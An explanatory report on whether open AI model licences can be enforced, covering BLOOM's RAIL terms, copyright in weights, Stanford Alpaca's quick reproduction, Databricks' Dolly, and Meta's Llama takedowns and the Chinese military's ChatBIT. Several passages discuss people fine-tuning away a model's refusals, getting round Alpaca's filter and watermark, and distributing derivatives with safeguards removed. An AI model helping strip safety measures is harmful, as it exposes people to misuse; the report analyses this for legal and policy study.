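Copyright would give a licensor the strongest case, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, whether or not they have agreed to a licence. If copyright does not protect the weights, people can copy them without BigScience's permission, and BigScience loses its strongest grounds for enforcing the licence.

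American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an AI system to a client who gives instructions to an artist. In its example, a user asks for a poem in Shakespeare's style, but the system determines the words, so the user is not the author. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where a developer chooses the data and the method but an automatic process sets the model's billions of weights.

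Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, however original they are. Weights may fall under this exclusion because they specify how a computer turns an input into an output.

One argument for copyright in model weights is that they seem similar to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects object code even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a program called a compiler produces object code by translating source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no such human-written original.

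A developer could also claim copyright in the selection of training data. American law protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged its contents with some creativity, and taking everything available on the web does not qualify. A developer who chose every example in a small fine-tuning dataset has a better claim, but would have to show that the weights reproduce that selection. AI companies also have a reason to avoid arguing that weights reproduce training data, since authors who sue them already say that models contain copies of their books.

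Henderson and Lemley are predicting what courts would decide, and they say the question needs a test case. Their analysis covers the United States, but they cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

### Whether a contract would work instead

Without copyright, a licensor has to rely on contract law, and a contract requires agreement. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but are much less likely to enforce terms that merely appear on a website. Meta and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, require a click on their official download pages, so people who get the models there have probably made a contract. A licence file in a folder of weights is weaker evidence of agreement. Requiring people to accept terms before downloading can therefore matter in court even if, as Gorwa and Veale complain, nobody checks the names they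 enter.

Federal copyright law can override even a valid contract, an effect lawyers call preemption. Congress deliberately left some material, such as facts and ideas, free for anyone to copy. A company could undo that decision if it could forbid copying through its terms of use. American courts disagree about how to tell a contract that recreates copyright from one that does something else.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it. Under this approach, copyright law almost never overrides a contract. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, when the lyrics website Genius, which did not own the songs, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying,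 which copyright law governs.

A California judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social media company X had sued a firm that collected and sold X users' public posts. Alsup ruled that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for posts it did not own.

These cases make courts less likely to enforce terms that forbid training a competing model on a model's output, or the part of BLOOM's licence that claims control over models trained on BLOOM's text. A ban on harassment is more likely to be enforced, because it concerns what a user does to other people. Henderson and Lemley think that narrow, specific bans of this kind could survive, especially in courts that follow the Chicago decision. If other judges adopted Alsup's reasoning, even those bans might be unenforceable.

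### Whom the terms reach, and what a lawsuit could win

A contract binds only those who made it. Suppose Ana accepts BLOOM's licence, fine-tunes the model and uploads the result without any terms. Ben downloads Ana's model and uses it to harass somebody. BigScience may have a claim against Ana for leaving out the restrictions, but Ben never agreed to them. If copyright protected the weights, Ben would need permission even though he hadn't agreed to the licence. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing.

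The outcome is uncertain even if Ana passes the restrictions on. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who writes about technology, examines a later version of the licence with the same flow-down wording and points out that having to include an enforceable term does not mean having to enforce it. The licence does not make clear whether BigScience could sue Ben, whether Ben's victim could, or whether Ana would have to. A company that had built its business on the model might not want to sue its own customers.

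Even if BigScience found Ben, sued him and won, it would struggle to show that his conduct had cost it any money, because it gave BLOOM away. A court might order Ben to stop, but Mitchell says such an order would have no cash value, and lawyers need to be paid in cash.

BLOOM's licence grants an irrevocable permission and has no termination clause, so Ana could argue that the permission continues after a breach. BigScience could reply that it granted the permission "subject to" the other terms, which include the restrictions. A sentence stating whether a breach ends the permission would have settled this.

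Other American laws offer little help against a person who fine-tunes away a model's refusals. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law, so that people do not break it merely by misusing access they already have, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights already has access to all of them. The Copyright Office has also said that getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not count as bypassing a digital lock on copyrighted work.

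Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction over misuse. Developers had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices over copies of its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley think AI companies have a reason besides the expense to stay out of court. Many collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a company that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms would help those websites sue it.

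Public authorities can sue over harmful uses of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024, for example, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's business law to sue the owners of websites that used altered open models to make fake nude images of people.

### Why training code is different

Copyright protection is much more certain for a fine-tuning script, because a person wrote it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the leading American case on free software licences, Robert Jacobsen's project gave away model railway software on terms that included crediting the authors. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the credits. A federal appeals court held that such terms can be copyright conditions, which lets a licensor sue for copyright infringement when they are broken, even if the software was free.

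A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who copies the software in breach of it does so without permission. Other terms are covenants, which are separate promises. If a user breaks a covenant, the permission continues and the licensor can sue only for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley explain that a copyright suit can enforce only limits that are tied directly to the grant of the copyright.

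BLOOM's licence permits redistribution "provided that You meet the following conditions", one of which is passing on the restrictions. The list of forbidden uses begins "You agree not to use", which sounds more like a promise than a condition. BigCode, a project that made models for programming, used safer wording in its own licence, making compliance with the list "a condition to the grants".

Even a carefully worded condition may not be enforceable through copyright. Another federal appeals court has required a connection between the condition and one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy or distribute. That connection is obvious when a developer redistributes a script without its author's name, because the distribution itself falls outside the licence's terms. But someone who uses the script to train a model that writes threats copies it no more than a user with a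 harmless dataset would, and the harm lies in what the model writes. The script's author could probably enforce a rule about credits through copyright, but might have only a contract claim over the threats.

The script is also easy to replace. Copyright protects a program's text, not its method, so anyone can write a new program that performs the same LoRA calculation, or download one with a permissive licence. A model trained with the script normally contains none of the script's text, so it is hard to argue that the script's restrictions apply to the model. Developers who used McDuff and colleagues' website to restrict source code therefore have a stronger legal right than those who restricted weights, but a determined user can do without the code.

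### Objections from lawyers, open-source developers and researchers

Several restrictions in BLOOM's licence are so broad that honest users cannot tell whether they comply. One forbids any use that has the effect of discriminating against people because of their personality. An employer who used BLOOM to pick outgoing applicants for a sales job might breach it. Another forbids using the model to give medical advice, and does not say whether supervision by a doctor makes a difference. A hospital team using BLOOM to draft discharge letters would want it to include instructions like "take these tablets with food", which are medical advice even if a doctor checks every letter.

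The RAIL Initiative suggests that users who have overcome a model's limitations should ask its author for a separate licence. This is reasonable if the author replies and the user is, for example, a hospital with time and lawyers. Henderson and Lemley argue that general bans on medical diagnosis could do harm if they became widespread, because they would also stop good uses.

Open-source developers object to any use restriction, however well drafted, because they want everyone to be free to run software for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute changed versions. The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licences do not meet the Open Source Definition, but still calls the more permissive ones "open". According to McDuff and colleagues, the spread of these licences was part of the reason the Open Source Initiative set out to define open source AI. The French government's centre for digital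 regulation, by contrast, prefers very open models whose licence forbids unethical use.

The dispute matters in practice because the flow-down clause prevents developers from releasing a derivative under an open-source licence. Using both types of licence in one project can create contradictory terms. The documentation of ccBT, a BitTorrent project, places its code under the open-source GPL-2.0 licence, which lets people distribute modified versions. It then adds a RAIL that does not permit derivatives or distribution, so a programmer cannot publish an improved version and comply with both licences.

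Use restrictions may also deter safety researchers more than people who intend harm. Testing a model's safety often means trying to defeat its safeguards, and Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to remove them intentionally. Henderson and Lemley point out that these terms contain no exception for good-faith research. A university scientist who publishes under their own name may drop a project to avoid a dispute with a large company, which an anonymous abuser has much less reason to fear.

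Henderson and Lemley also dislike companies writing rules for the public. They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses after public debate. In the United States, however, the Constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech. A private licence could forbid such speech, if courts were willing to enforce the term.

### What the terms can do without a court

A licence may influence people who will never face a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it. They also observe that machine learning researchers tend to take licence terms seriously. If so, a RAIL could have more effect on a conscientious reader than Salesforce's request did, although Wilkinson-Ryan studied contracts in general, not model licences.

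Licence terms can also give a platform a reason to act. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors who find a breach to contact the user first, in case it was a mistake, and then ask the hosting site to take the model down. It describes going to court as the exception. Hugging Face could cite a licence term when it removed the model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing. This approach works best when someone publishes a derivative without the required restrictions, because anyone can see that the text is missing. If a company uses a model privately to screen job applicants, there is nothing on the platform to remove.

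The clearest sign that these licences influence developers comes from large companies. The South Korean telephone company SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* tells its developers to consult the company's open-source office before building a service on a model with this licence. It treats automated credit scoring as forbidden and sends less certain cases, such as a counselling chatbot or a hiring tool, for review. Developers who fine-tune BLOOM must also pass on its restrictions. The guide does not say whether SK Telecom has ever abandoned a project because of the licence, but it does make an employee responsible for asking whether a use is allowed, which a README rarely does.

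Mitchell thinks that a credible legal threat can deter people even if nobody sues, and proposes a stronger licence to make the threat more credible. The licence would explicitly require every user to agree to the restrictions. Companies that pass the model on would have to enforce those restrictions and report suspected breaches to the original developer. Victims of misuse could sue in their own right. These changes would answer the questions about Ana and Ben, but they would not create copyright in the weights or bind anyone who had not agreed to any terms.

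These methods all depend on somebody noticing the breach. McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, say that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". Software can find copies of licensed code but cannot easily detect how people use them. McDuff and colleagues suggest hidden marks in a model's output, methods for recognising a model's derivatives, and a public place to report violations. Small research groups would benefit most because they are least able to monitor their users.

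### California's AI Transparency Act

California has made one type of licence term compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Act covers developers of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. These developers must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio that their systems produce. The label must identify the system and the date. The Act does not cover text, so it does not affect a model like BLOOM.

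The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* (2024) requires a developer who licenses a system covered by the Act to bind the licensee, by contract, to keep the system's labelling function. If the developer discovers that the licensee has changed the system so that it no longer adds labels, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

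A company that has to comply cannot safely use a licence like BLOOM's, because the licence grants an irrevocable permission that the company may have to revoke. A standard permissive licence is also a problem because it does not require anyone to keep the labels.

The state attorney general and certain other authorities can seek an injunction and $5,000 per violation from a developer, with each day counting as a separate violation. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act. Before it took effect, Henderson and Lemley doubted that the compulsory term would achieve much, because they did not expect anyone to enforce it against licensees. But because the statute itself requires anyone who loses the licence to stop using the system, the state should not have to prove that copyright protects the weights.

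Open-weight models remain difficult to control. The developer has to act only if it knows about a change to the model, and revoking a licence does not delete the user's copy. Someone who got the model from a third party may not be a licensee.

In August 2026 the legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would remove the million-user threshold and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Without the threshold, the Act would also apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and offers it to the public.

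From 1 January 2027 the Act will also prohibit websites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering a system that fails to meet the labelling requirement. This rule does not depend on a licence, so it can apply to a copy that somebody has uploaded without any terms.

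## Stanford Alpaca (2023): research-only terms on an inexpensive method

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University turned a raw language model into a chat assistant, Alpaca, for about $600. They restricted its use to academic research. One developer had a working imitation within two days, and within a month a company had rebuilt the method for commercial use without breaking Stanford's terms.

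### How Stanford made Alpaca

A model that has only learned to predict web text tends to continue a request instead of answering it. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-J, the model Kilcher used for GPT-4chan, responded to a request for five science fiction books with an anecdote about procrastination. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers corrects this, but having people write the examples is slow and expensive.

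Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a commercial model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write their training examples. They gave it samples from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct, and told it to write and answer more instructions of the same kind. Requesting 20 instructions at once kept the cost down, and the full set of 52,002 examples cost less than $500.

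The Stanford researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta had released to academic researchers the month before. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, which cost less than $100 to rent.

In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers in 90 cases and text-davinci-003's in 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. Alpaca seemed more prone than text-davinci-003 to making things up, and wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Even so, a university group had come close to a commercial model on everyday tasks for the price of a laptop.

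### What Stanford released, and on what terms

On 13 March Taori and colleagues published the examples, the code for generating them, the training settings and an online demonstration. The training code came later because it depended on support for LLaMA that Hugging Face had not finished. The team held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance.

In April they published a weight difference. For each weight in the model, it contains

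D = W_Alpaca − W_LLaMA

Anyone who has LLaMA's weights can reconstruct Alpaca by adding the weight difference that Stanford released. Tatsu Lab's download page, *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, gives the steps. The weight difference is useless without LLaMA, so Stanford could share its own work without distributing Meta's. By then this gave LLaMA's weights little protection, because they had leaked online in early March.

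The table shows the licences in the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Stanford Alpaca* reproduces. The date of the weight difference comes from Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023).

| Part | First published | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 13 March 2023 | CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use |
| Code for generating the examples | 13 March 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Training code | After 13 March 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
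| Weight difference | 13 April 2023 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

The project's other files list two more licences for the examples. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* puts both code and data under Apache 2.0. The project's datasheet, Taori and colleagues' *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, lists ODC-By, an open-data licence that mainly requires attribution. It also prohibits commercial uses that compete with OpenAI.

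Stanford apparently first released the examples under ODC-By. A developer who copied them on 13 March also copied the text of that licence, in a change labelled *Licenses and whatnot*. ODC-By allows commercial use, and publishing the data under new terms later does not withdraw that permission. People who got the examples that day may therefore still have Stanford's permission to use them commercially. That would not settle any claim by OpenAI, since ODC-By includes a warning that private contracts may also apply to a dataset's contents.

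Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca:

- LLaMA had a non-commercial licence, which Alpaca inherited.
- OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI.
- The team had not designed adequate safety measures, so Alpaca was not ready for general use.

A developer could avoid the first two problems by changing the base model and the examples. The safety problem would remain, but a ban on commercial use is a poor remedy for it, because someone who offers an unsafe chatbot to the public for free may still comply.

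### Copies within two days

A developer with the username tloen began *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) about six hours after Stanford's first upload. Stanford had not yet released its training code, so tloen wrote a script that used LoRA to reproduce the published results.

By the evening of 14 March, less than 37 hours after Stanford's upload, tloen had also published a trained adapter and a browser-based demonstration. The script took under five hours on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On the page for *Alpaca-LoRA*, tloen judged its answers comparable to those of Stanford's model, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". The evidence was a handful of side-by-side examples, including one in which both models named Emmanuel Macron as the king of France.

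Alpaca-LoRA probably did not break any of Stanford's terms. It was free, tloen said it was for research, and the ODC-By licence allowed anyone to copy the examples. A later change, *Clarify that dataset is still ODC-By*, added a note about this licence.

The script fetched LLaMA from a copy on Hugging Face, so users could get the model without applying to Meta for permission. The last item on tloen's to-do list was "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

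Willison (2023) reported in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* that by 16 March the company Replicate had trained its own copy of Alpaca and published step-by-step instructions. Readers could rent the necessary hardware for a few hours.

### Why a licence could not cover the method

Stanford's code had a permissive licence, but a stricter one would have changed little. Copyright does not cover a program's method, and tloen had written a separate program. A competent programmer could work from the choice of base model, the examples and the training settings alone.

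Stanford would have struggled to patent Alpaca's method, because it had adapted the data generation from Self-Instruct and used Hugging Face's standard training code.

Taori and colleagues made a similar point in defending the release, arguing that once they had described the recipe, publishing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple. If they were right, restricting the data, code and weights could not have removed much risk either, and the important decision was whether to describe the method at all. They acknowledged that the description could help bad actors, but thought it might also prompt researchers to work on defences.

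Their argument is most convincing when applied to people who can program. Ready-made weights save other people much work, and The Gradient objected to the release of GPT-4chan for the same reason. tloen's browser demonstration let people try the imitation without training anything. A licence on weights therefore covers something valuable, although it does not stop a skilled person from training new ones.

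### The demonstration Stanford withdrew

Stanford kept more control over its online demonstration because it ran the model itself. It used OpenAI's moderation service to filter out harmful content. It also added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the wording that lets others detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. Visitors had to follow terms that ruled out commercial use.

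Taori and colleagues later took the demonstration down. They said it had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible, and cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

Shutting down the demo cut off every visitor, whether or not they had read the terms. It had no effect on people with their own copies of the model, which lacked Stanford's filter and watermark. Taori and colleagues had expected people to get round both measures by training their own models or using the weights once Stanford released them, but hoped the measures would still help to establish norms for responsible deployment.

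Stanford closed the demonstration but left the code and data online. Closing the demonstration probably reduced casual misuse, since it was the easiest way for people without technical skills to use Alpaca. Withdrawing the code and data would have achieved much less, because other people already had the data and tloen's script did not depend on Stanford's code.

### Databricks starts again with its own data

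Databricks, which sells data and machine-learning software, took Stanford's terms more seriously, though not at first. On 24 March 2023 Conover and colleagues announced Dolly, a model they had made by fine-tuning GPT-J on Stanford's examples for 30 minutes on one machine. After this training, the model listed five titles when asked for five science fiction books, one of them twice.

Dolly avoided LLaMA's licence by using GPT-J, but its training examples still came from OpenAI's model. Conover and colleagues nevertheless promoted models like Dolly as something "every company can own". Willison (2023), in a note on *Hello Dolly*, regretted that they had reused "license-encumbered" data and predicted that somebody would soon make a free replacement.

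Databricks did so itself less than three weeks later. In its announcement, partly reposted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly* (2023), the company said people most often asked "can I use this commercially?" Its answer was "probably not!" Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the "whole community has been tiptoeing around this", according to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*.

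More than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 new examples in March and April. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023) describes the exercise as a contest, with questions such as why people like comedy films. Employees also improved their colleagues' entries, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The company told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia.

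This was a much more expensive way to get data. If each example took ten minutes, the employees spent 2,500 hours on the work. Stanford had paid less than $500 for more than three times as many examples.

| | Alpaca | Dolly 1.0 | Dolly 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 12B |
| Author of the examples | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | Databricks employees |
| Outside terms that stood in the way of commercial use | Meta's and OpenAI's | OpenAI's and Stanford's | None |

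Databricks released Dolly 2.0's code, data and weights for commercial use on 12 April. It kept Alpaca's basic method but avoided both of Stanford's legal reasons for barring commercial use.

Stanford's safety objection was harder to remove. Conover and colleagues had warned that the first Dolly could give false or offensive answers, and urged users "to exercise good judgment" when designing applications. For the second version, Ghodsi told VentureBeat that staff had reviewed all the answers in the dataset. Such a review could catch bad examples, but it does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A company could therefore comply with all the applicable terms and still offer businesses a model with much the same weakness that made Stanford consider Alpaca unready for general use.

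### Which users the terms moved

Databricks, which sells to other businesses, says that users' questions prompted the new dataset and does not mention a complaint from OpenAI. The company also stood to gain, because it could advertise the first model of its kind that was free for commercial use. Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE that he hoped people would train their own versions on Databricks.

Stanford was itself subject to Meta's terms, and it followed them even though this somewhat hindered its research. It waited a month to publish anything from which people could recover Alpaca's weights, while tloen published an adapter the day after Alpaca's release. As an individual with no customers or institution to protect, tloen could publish first and leave the question of Meta's permission to a later disclaimer.

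Other people may have overlooked the terms. In *License Conflict*, a Hugging Face user pointed out that the developer of the gpt2-alpaca model had trained it on Stanford's examples but published it under the permissive MIT licence. The complaint depends on a restriction on data carrying over to a model trained on it. Stanford's README says that such models "should not be used outside of research purposes", which sounds more like a request than a licence condition.

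Databricks' behaviour is good evidence that a company will spend money to avoid a dispute over commercial rights, but much weaker evidence about terms that forbid harassment or disinformation. A paying customer has a reason to ask whether a product is legal to sell, but is less likely to ask how strangers might abuse it.

### Bans on training competing models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had a reason to want such a ban. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *Alpaca*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a competitor with paid access to a model could come close to cloning it. He added that nobody had tested in court whether a company could stop commercial imitations. Henderson and Lemley's more recent analysis gives companies little reason to be confident that they could.

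Databricks has since adopted restrictions like the one it worked to avoid. The licence for DBRX, a language model it released in 2024, forbids using the model to improve any other large language model except DBRX's derivatives, according to Gradient Flow's *Databricks Open Model License*. Databricks also passes on Google's rule that customers who use Google's models through its platform may not use the models or their output to develop "a similar or competing product or service". Read literally, this could cover a small company that fine-tunes its own customer-service model on a Google model's answers.

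It is hard to tell how these bans vary across the industry. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Its overview has 15 categories, such as weapons, fraud and child safety, but none is specifically about training competing models. A search found no side-by-side comparison of the clauses that ban this.

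Their other findings suggest that a developer who wants to train on a model's answers will find it tedious to check the terms. Terms differ widely between companies, change at irregular intervals and usually become stricter. Google's are spread over several documents, so users may not know which ones apply. It is also unclear how companies enforce their terms.

Davidson and colleagues propose that companies adopt a standard addendum permitting genuine research with ethical oversight. Such an addendum could have allowed Stanford to train Alpaca without worrying about OpenAI's terms. Publishing the 52,002 examples would have been harder to cover, because a competitor could download them without opening an OpenAI account.

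## Meta's Llama licence: breaches and responses

Stanford built Alpaca on a model that Meta had released only to researchers. Meta soon opened its later Llama models to businesses, under its own licence, which forbids a long list of uses. Unlike a hobbyist or a university group, Meta can afford to pursue people who ignore its terms. In three well-known cases it objected to how others had used its models, with very different results.

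### What a Llama user agrees to

The newest Llama licence is Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). People accept it by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the material. It lets them use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free. Developers own the changes they make, while Meta keeps its rights in the original.

The licence covers Meta's fine-tuning code as well as the weights, whereas BigScience left BLOOM's code under Apache 2.0. Covering the code makes little practical difference, because a developer who uses somebody else's script still needs Meta's weights.

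Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which it can refuse. The count includes all the products of a company and its affiliates, even those unrelated to Llama. The limit applies only at the release date, so a start-up that reaches 800 million users two years later does not have to ask. It therefore lets Meta refuse the model to its largest existing rivals and affects almost no one else. But it puts Meta at a disadvantage in Europe, because the European Commission does not accept a licence with such a threshold as open source under the AI Act.

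Anyone who distributes Llama or a derivative has to include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". Copies of the model must also carry a copyright notice. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the words are prominent enough in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not in a footnote at the end of a four-page article. A developer who trains a different model on Llama's answers must begin that model's name with "Llama", even if the new model contains none of Meta's weights. Like BLOOM's flow-down clause, these duties are easy to check in anything a developer publishes.

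Meta's licence allows it to end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. BLOOM's licence left open whether a breach ends the permission. Users can also lose the Llama licence without breaching it. For example, a publisher that uses Llama loses its permission on the day it sues Meta claiming that the model infringes the copyright in its books.

### The acceptable-use policy

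The licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forbids uses including harassment, fraud, malware, military work and espionage. Some of the policy's clauses are better drafted than BLOOM's. It forbids only the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine and other professions, so a team of licensed doctors should be able to comply, whereas BLOOM's licence bans medical advice. It also forbids users from passing off generated text as human, rather than requiring them to label it in every context as BLOOM's does.

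Other clauses are very broad. The policy bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and Meta gives the example of an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid. The policy also forbids disinformation under a heading about intentional deception, but the FAQ's definition includes inaccurate information that misleads people by accident. This leaves it unclear whether the rule covers unintentional errors.

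The policy also denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, a licence for multimodal models, which process images as well as text. As Meta explains the rule, a programmer in Paris who works for a company in Chicago may fine-tune such a model for the employer but not for a personal project. Meta has no way of knowing whether the programmer complies. European customers may still use finished products that contain the model.

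### From research-only terms to a commercial licence

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the original LLaMA to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. The researchers had to request access and agree to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Less than five months later, Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) allowed commercial use. It also introduced a ban on using the model's output to improve any other large language model, much like the OpenAI term that had troubled Stanford. Meta kept this ban for Llama 3 in April 2024 but dropped it from Llama 3.1 onwards, and now asks only that the improved model have "Llama" in its name. Meta first excluded European developers with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is practically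 the same as Llama 4's, apart from names and web addresses.

Meta did not extend the relaxed terms to its older models. When it edited the Llama 3 licence in August 2026, it changed only the web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* (2026). Developers may therefore train a new model on answers from Llama 3.1 but not on answers from Llama 3, so they need to know which model generated a dataset.

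### The leak of the original weights

About a week after Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers, somebody posted a torrent link to the complete weights on 4chan. Torrents let users download pieces of a file directly from one another's computers. According to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*, a user proposed adding the link to the documentation in Meta's repository.

On 6 March 2023 Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later a contractor sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) to GitHub. It concerned llama-dl, a repository whose script downloaded LLaMA from another site. The contractor alleged that most forks infringed Meta's copyright to the same extent, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

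Hosts have a strong reason to comply with such notices. American copyright law protects a host from liability for its users' copying if it promptly removes the material, without requiring it to decide who is right. The person who uploaded the material can object, and the copyright owner must then sue to keep it offline. A lawsuit would have required Meta to defend its claim to own copyright in the weights, a claim Henderson and Lemley consider doubtful.

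The figure of 403 repositories makes the response look more effective than it was. The forks contained a script for downloading the weights, so removing the forks did not affect the weights. The torrent had no host that could take it down. A week after the removals, tloen's script used a copy of the weights hosted on Hugging Face.

People who downloaded the torrent bypassed Meta's application process and did not agree to any terms. The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder to find for people searching GitHub or Hugging Face, but they did not stop hobbyists who followed the news on forums.

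### Chinese military research

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had fine-tuned from a Llama model to answer military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had designed ChatBIT to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and planned to explore its use in strategic planning and command. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters on 1 November, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

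Pomfret and Pang also found that two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with ties to the PLA had described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper they found described using Llama to process data for the police.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It is not certain that the policy applied to ChatBIT, because reports leave its base model unclear. Reuters identified the model as Llama 2 13B but gave its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, which suggests the original. The policy applied to anyone who used Llama 2, but if the researchers had a leaked copy of the original, they may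 never have accepted any terms from Meta.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much, calling its 100,000 military training dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading, because those tokens are used to train the base model, which the researchers got for free. Stanford fine-tuned Alpaca on only about half as many examples. Better reasons for doubt are that the researchers did not explain how they measured ChatBIT's performance or say whether anybody had put it into service, and that Reuters could not confirm what it could do.

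Meta stated its position, but Reuters did not report that anyone had removed a model or stopped using one. Meta could have ended the licence, which would have obliged the researchers to delete Llama, but it would have had to trust a foreign military institute to do so and to tell the truth about it. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang that he did not see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar". In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the military ban as a challenge.

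On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. It did this by making an exception to its ban on military use, which is still in the Llama 4 policy of April 2025. Meta invites government agencies to ask for permission for uses the policy forbids.

With exceptions for chosen governments, the ban lets Meta decide which armed forces may use Llama, and no longer commits Meta to keeping it out of warfare. A Pentagon contractor has good reason to get permission, since the US government and Meta can both hold it to account. The PLA's researchers had already shown that they could use Llama without permission.

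### The notice to Heretic

In May 2026 a company representing Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which distributed derivatives of Llama. The project removed them from all the repositories it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. In a statement quoted in Techyon's *Meta Legal Notice Spurs Heretic Project's Recantation of Llama Model Derivatives*, a developer called p-e-w announced that the project was "recanting" the models. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that the specific legal claims are not fully public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta relied on copyright, a breach of the licence or both. The removal did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded. The project also announced that it would reduce its dependence on individual hosting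 companies.

### Whom Meta could reach

Hugging Face, GitHub and Heretic all complied without a court order. Each controlled public repositories and could expect more trouble from a dispute with Meta than from deleting some files. The Chinese researchers were just as easy to identify, because they had put their names on their paper, but that was not enough to enforce the licence. They did not depend on any company that Meta could ask to cut them off, and a lawsuit under the Llama licence would have to take place in California.

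All three cases were also unusually visible. Somebody posted the leaked weights on a public forum, the military researchers published a paper, and Heretic offered its models for download. Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what it outputs, unless they share it.

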